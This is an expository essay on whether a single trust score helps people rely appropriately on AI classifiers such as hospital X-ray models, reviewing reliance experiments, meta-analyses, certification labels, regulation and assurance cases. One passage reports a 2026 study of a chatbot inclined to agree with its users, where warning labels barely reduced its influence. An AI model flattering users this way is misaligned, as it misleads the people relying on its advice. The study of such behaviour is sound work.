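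A score that only makes people trust a model more will lead them to accept more of its wrong answers as well as more of its right ones. Helping people tell the two apart is harder. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and counted seven in which an intervention such as an explanation improved appropriate reliance, five in which it did harm and six in which it had no clear effect. Twenty of the experiments used novices, so they show little about doctors.

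### What a stated accuracy does

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested the effect of a single accuracy figure on 1,994 people. Each participant read descriptions of forty speed-dating events and predicted, for each one, whether one person would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Some participants were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data. These were the true accuracies of four real models that made the same predictions on all forty events, so every participant got the same advice.

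People told the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally switched to its answer more often than people told a lower figure or none. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched. Halfway through, participants learned that the model had been right on 16 of the first 20 events. After that, the stated figure still had an effect, but it explained only 1.4% of the variation. Giving it less weight was sensible, since a model that was 95% accurate on such events would have only a 1.6% chance of getting 16 or fewer of the 20 right.

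In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model was right on only 11 of the first 20 events. Once participants knew this, whether they had read a stated accuracy of 60% or 90% no longer made a detectable difference. A third experiment did find a difference after the same poor result, but it compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%. The stated accuracy therefore matters most before users have any experience of the model, when they are also least able to check it. Showing doctors the model's results at their own hospital should weaken the influence of an outdated score.

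Yin and colleagues measured how often people followed the model, and showing people a higher figure did not help them tell its right predictions from its wrong ones. A ten-cent bonus for each correct answer made no difference either, but doctors have much more at stake.

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of deception detection, found that people trusted a model more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy, even though 50% is no better than a coin toss when two answers are equally common. Adding an explanation of the figure as a number of correct answers out of a total almost removed the effect. A hospital could explain a trust score in the same way, by telling doctors how many cases out of 100 the model is likely to get wrong.

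A second number can help too. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, asked 196 people to rate two models that read handwritten digits. The first had a "test accuracy" of 99% and a "validation accuracy" of 80%, and the second had 95% and 90%. In this study, test accuracy works like accuracy on the training data, so the 99% may come from memorising examples. Participants rated the second model as more trustworthy, by about 0.7 standard deviations. People who saw only the test accuracies would probably have preferred the first model. But the researchers had explained both measures beforehand, and participants only had to rate the models, not decide when to follow them.

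Newen and colleagues also showed 100 of these participants a map of where each model was uncertain. Participants trusted the model with fewer uncertain points more, but they were no more satisfied with the map as an explanation than the other group was with the percentages.

### What people say and what they do

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to label 15 tweets as offensive or harmless, then to label the same tweets again with a model's help. The models were 97%, 76% or 3% accurate. Some participants saw four highlighted words as an explanation, either the words the model relied on or words chosen at random. The analysis covered 286 people in nine groups.

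Self-reported trust rose with accuracy, and explanations never increased it. Behaviour followed a different pattern, as the results for the 97% model show.

| Explanation | Self-reported trust | Switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one | Switched from a wrong answer to the model's right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 2.7 | 36% | 32% |
| Random words | 2.7 | 17% | 19% |
| None | 3.0 | 6% | 26% |

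Each percentage is out of the occasions when that kind of switch was possible. People who saw faithful explanations reported less trust than those who saw none, but they switched to the model's wrong answer six times as often. Each group had only about 32 people, and with the 97% model each person had only about one chance to make that switch, so 36% and 6% correspond to roughly eleven people and two. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous. Still, a hospital would learn little about how its doctors used a model by asking whether they trusted it.

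They also conclude that explanations cannot fool users into trusting a bad classifier, but their bad classifier was wrong 97% of the time, which anyone would notice. A model that is wrong on one X-ray in five is a more realistic danger, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether explanations could make users trust it.

Doctors may pay little attention to a number when it conflicts with what they see. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students images with highlighted regions and asked whether they would recommend the model. Each image came with an invented fidelity score near 0 or near 1, and participants had learned what the score meant. On chest X-rays, the doctors based their recommendations on whether the highlighted region was medically relevant. The students tended to follow the fidelity score.

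Neither habit is safe, since the model may not have used the medically relevant region, and a faithful map may show that the model is bad. The evidence about students is weaker. For the individual comparisons, Han and colleagues kept only students who had misdiagnosed all four images, which would happen by guessing only one time in 16, and some results were not statistically significant.

Fuller explanations can also make a model's errors more convincing. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, had six radiologists judge 36 lung nodules with help from a model that was wrong in half the cases. For some cases the radiologists saw only the model's prediction, for others they also saw scores for features such as roundness, and for the rest they saw example images as well. With the fullest explanation,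 they did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. They also tended to be more confident in the wrong predictions. The model's reported accuracy is 93%, so the gains could outweigh the losses in ordinary use, but a test in which half the predictions were wrong can't show whether they would.

Explanations can make people more confident in themselves without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants' average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw explanations as well as the AI's prediction, but their accuracy did not improve.

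Results from real clinical work are more encouraging. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight sleep specialists to mark brief awakenings in overnight recordings (*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*). When the specialists used the AI to check their finished work, a version with explanations improved their detection of individual events by about 30% more than a version without. Specialists with AI help also outperformed unaided specialists, but they were scored against the same clinical standard the AI was trained on, so copying the AI would tend to raise a specialist's score.

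Most of the specialists preferred having the AI's help from the start, which was faster, even though their counts were more accurate when they used it as a final check. Kraft and colleagues also cite earlier research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway. Doctors' preferences and stated opinions are therefore poor substitutes for measuring their diagnoses.

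### Results across many experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People who had AI predictions with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people who had the predictions alone. With a 0.09 advantage, someone with an explanation would outperform someone with only the prediction in about 52.5% of random pairs. Leaving out the studies with the highest risk of bias reduced this advantage to 0.07, which was no longer statistically significant.

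This is compatible with a more pessimistic 2024 result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 74 studies and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. A doctor can make better decisions with an AI's help than without it and still do worse than the AI alone.

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same 74 studies and found that only ten told participants the right answer after each case. In studies that gave explanations without this feedback, the person and model together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, though the estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no benefit. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies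 may explain the result. But the pattern makes sense, because people can't learn when to overrule a model if they never find out when it was wrong.

None of these meta-analyses tests a model-level trust score. They suggest that a hospital would probably gain more from showing radiologists the confirmed diagnoses than from adding another number to the screen.

### Certification labels

People can recognise a certification label without understanding the tests behind it. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. A label increased trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but worries about model performance were harder to address. The study measured attitudes, so it does not show whether labels would lead people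 to rely on the right systems.

Attitudes can change with little effect on behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used a chatbot that was inclined to agree with them. Warnings about this tendency, or about its possible effects, slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their view of its objectivity, but did little to reduce the influence of its advice. A certificate on a classifier could work differently, but anyone introducing one should test whether it changes decisions as well as opinions.

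People also care who issues a label. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study about labels for AI models, one interviewee wanted a central authority so that developers could not all invent their own labels. Another distinguished trust in AI generally from trust in a label that describes a model's performance. A seller's own trust score has the same weakness as a self-awarded label, however good its formula, because the seller chooses the data and decides whether to publish the score.

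VDE SPEC 90012, which the German technical association VDE published in 2022, rates transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability separately, on a scale from A to G like the one on energy labels. A buyer can see, for example, that a product has an A for privacy and an E for reliability. The specification does not set minimum grades, so the buyer still has to decide whether an E is good enough.

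### What standards and regulators ask for

A single trust score is not sufficient evidence under the main standards and rules for classifiers. ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 international technical specification for assessing classifier performance, describes many measures, including accuracy, precision, recall and AUC, and sets no general pass mark.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, privacy and fairness, and describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics. That is hard to reconcile with a weighted average, where a high privacy score can offset a low safety score. The framework also recommends that developers pair accuracy figures with test sets that realistically represent the expected conditions of use.

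In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the level of accuracy and the measures used in the system's instructions for use. The article does not specify a measure or a minimum level. Harmonised standards are supposed to add detail, and a system that conforms to them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2.

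These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The second group would normally include an X-ray classifier sold as a medical device.

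The US Food and Drug Administration also asks for more than a single score. Its 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that companies describe their test data, report results with confidence intervals and for relevant groups of patients, and plan how they will monitor performance. For software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, the agency's 2022 guidance on clinical performance assessment discusses studies that compare doctors' performance with and without the software. Unlike tests of the model alone, such studies can detect the over-reliance that Gallée and colleagues found.

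### A trust score in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. The author divides the main claim into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and explains why that evidence supports it. The safety case is the best-known type.

Suppose the hospital wants the X-ray model to clear images that it confidently labels "no pneumonia" and to send all the others to a radiologist. The main claim is that this arrangement is safe enough at this hospital. Part of the case might look like this:

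| Smaller claim | Main evidence | Possible use of a score |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of the cleared images show pneumonia | A random sample of the hospital's own images, with a statistical bound | None, because the error rate answers the question directly |
| The method for choosing doubtful images is the best available | A comparison of several methods on the same images | AUGRC over the levels of coverage the hospital might use |
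| The model does not depend on hospital markers | Predictions with the markers covered | Explanation alignment, to help decide what else to cover |
| Radiologists handle the remaining images well | A study of radiologists with and without the model | None |
| Performance does not deteriorate | Regular diagnosis of a random sample | The Brier score, as an alarm |

The scores help people choose between methods, look for faults and notice changes. None of them supports the main claim alone.

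Writing down why a score supports a claim exposes flaws in the argument. A company might argue that its model misses few cases because its NetTrustScore is above 0.8, the pass mark that Ainam and colleagues used. If one patient in ten has pneumonia, a model that always answers "no pneumonia" with full confidence scores 0.90 and misses every case. A reviewer would find this out by asking how the score supports the claim, but might miss it if shown only the score and the pass mark.

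An assurance case can still be one-sided, since the company that wants approval usually writes it. It also takes longer to read than a number, and reviewers need enough expertise to recognise missing evidence.

### The case for a headline number

A hospital choosing among 30 models can't commission a full study of each. A score that measures something relevant can reduce the list to five, if the seller did not choose the test images. Without a score, the buyer may rely on price or reputation, which could be worse guides. Some interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* worried that technical measures would overwhelm end-users or fail to interest them, so a complete profile may go unread. The experiment by Newen and colleagues suggests two percentages as a compromise, since people without special training could use them after a short explanation.

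A single score is also useful for monitoring, where its change matters more than its level. If the same model's Brier score worsens every month on comparable patients, the hospital has a reason to investigate, even if the score doesn't reveal the cause.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that also measures users' trust and warns them when it doesn't match the system's trustworthiness. It calculates one number from 0 to 1 for the system and another for the user's trust, which it estimates from the user's ratings and how often they accept its answers. If the user's number is higher by more than a set threshold, the chatbot treats the user as over-trusting and displays a warning.

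The system's number can hide the difference between having no evidence and having evidence that is evenly split. The program takes the midpoint between the share of evidence that supports trusting the system and the share that does not count against it. With no evidence, these shares are 0 and 1, so the number is 0.5. With plenty of evidence, split evenly for and against, both shares are 0.5, and the number is again 0.5. A certifier should order more tests in the first case and investigate the failures in the second.

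After 15 sessions with the chatbot, Ding and colleagues found that the system's number started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the user's task. They also found that adjusting the threshold for risk did not make the warnings sensitive to risk. They conclude that the comparison should use the underlying evidence rather than two numbers derived from it. The trial was small, and the evidence about the system came from an observer's judgements, so the trial shows problems in one design but does not prove that every such design has them.

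### Optimising for the score

When a hospital uses a single number to decide which model to buy, developers have a reason to raise that number in the easiest way they can. This problem, often called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart, affects any measure that becomes a target. The NIST framework also warns that developers can game measurements or oversimplify them.

A trust score's formula sometimes makes it easy to game. A developer can often raise NetTrustScore by exaggerating confidence, raise an explanation score by switching from LIME to SHAP, or raise an index by leaving out its weakest component. None of these changes makes a diagnosis more accurate. The developer may not be dishonest, because trying several settings and keeping the one with the highest score tends to exploit such weaknesses by accident.

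A better formula prevents only some ways of inflating a score. Developers can't improve a calibrated model's expected Brier score by exaggerating its confidence, but they can improve it by testing on easier patients. The X-ray model in the earlier example misclassified 2% of standard images and 10% of bedside ones, so a developer who tested it on very few bedside images could truthfully report an accuracy near 98%, even to a hospital that takes many bedside images.

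The hospital can prevent this by choosing the test images itself, in the proportions it expects in use, and keeping them secret. Apart from luck, the developer can then raise the score only by making the model better at what the score measures. But the developer's time is limited, and working on the score leaves less of it for improving how well the model works for children or how clearly it flags uncertain predictions. If the hospital cares about those too, it has to test them and make them conditions of the purchase.
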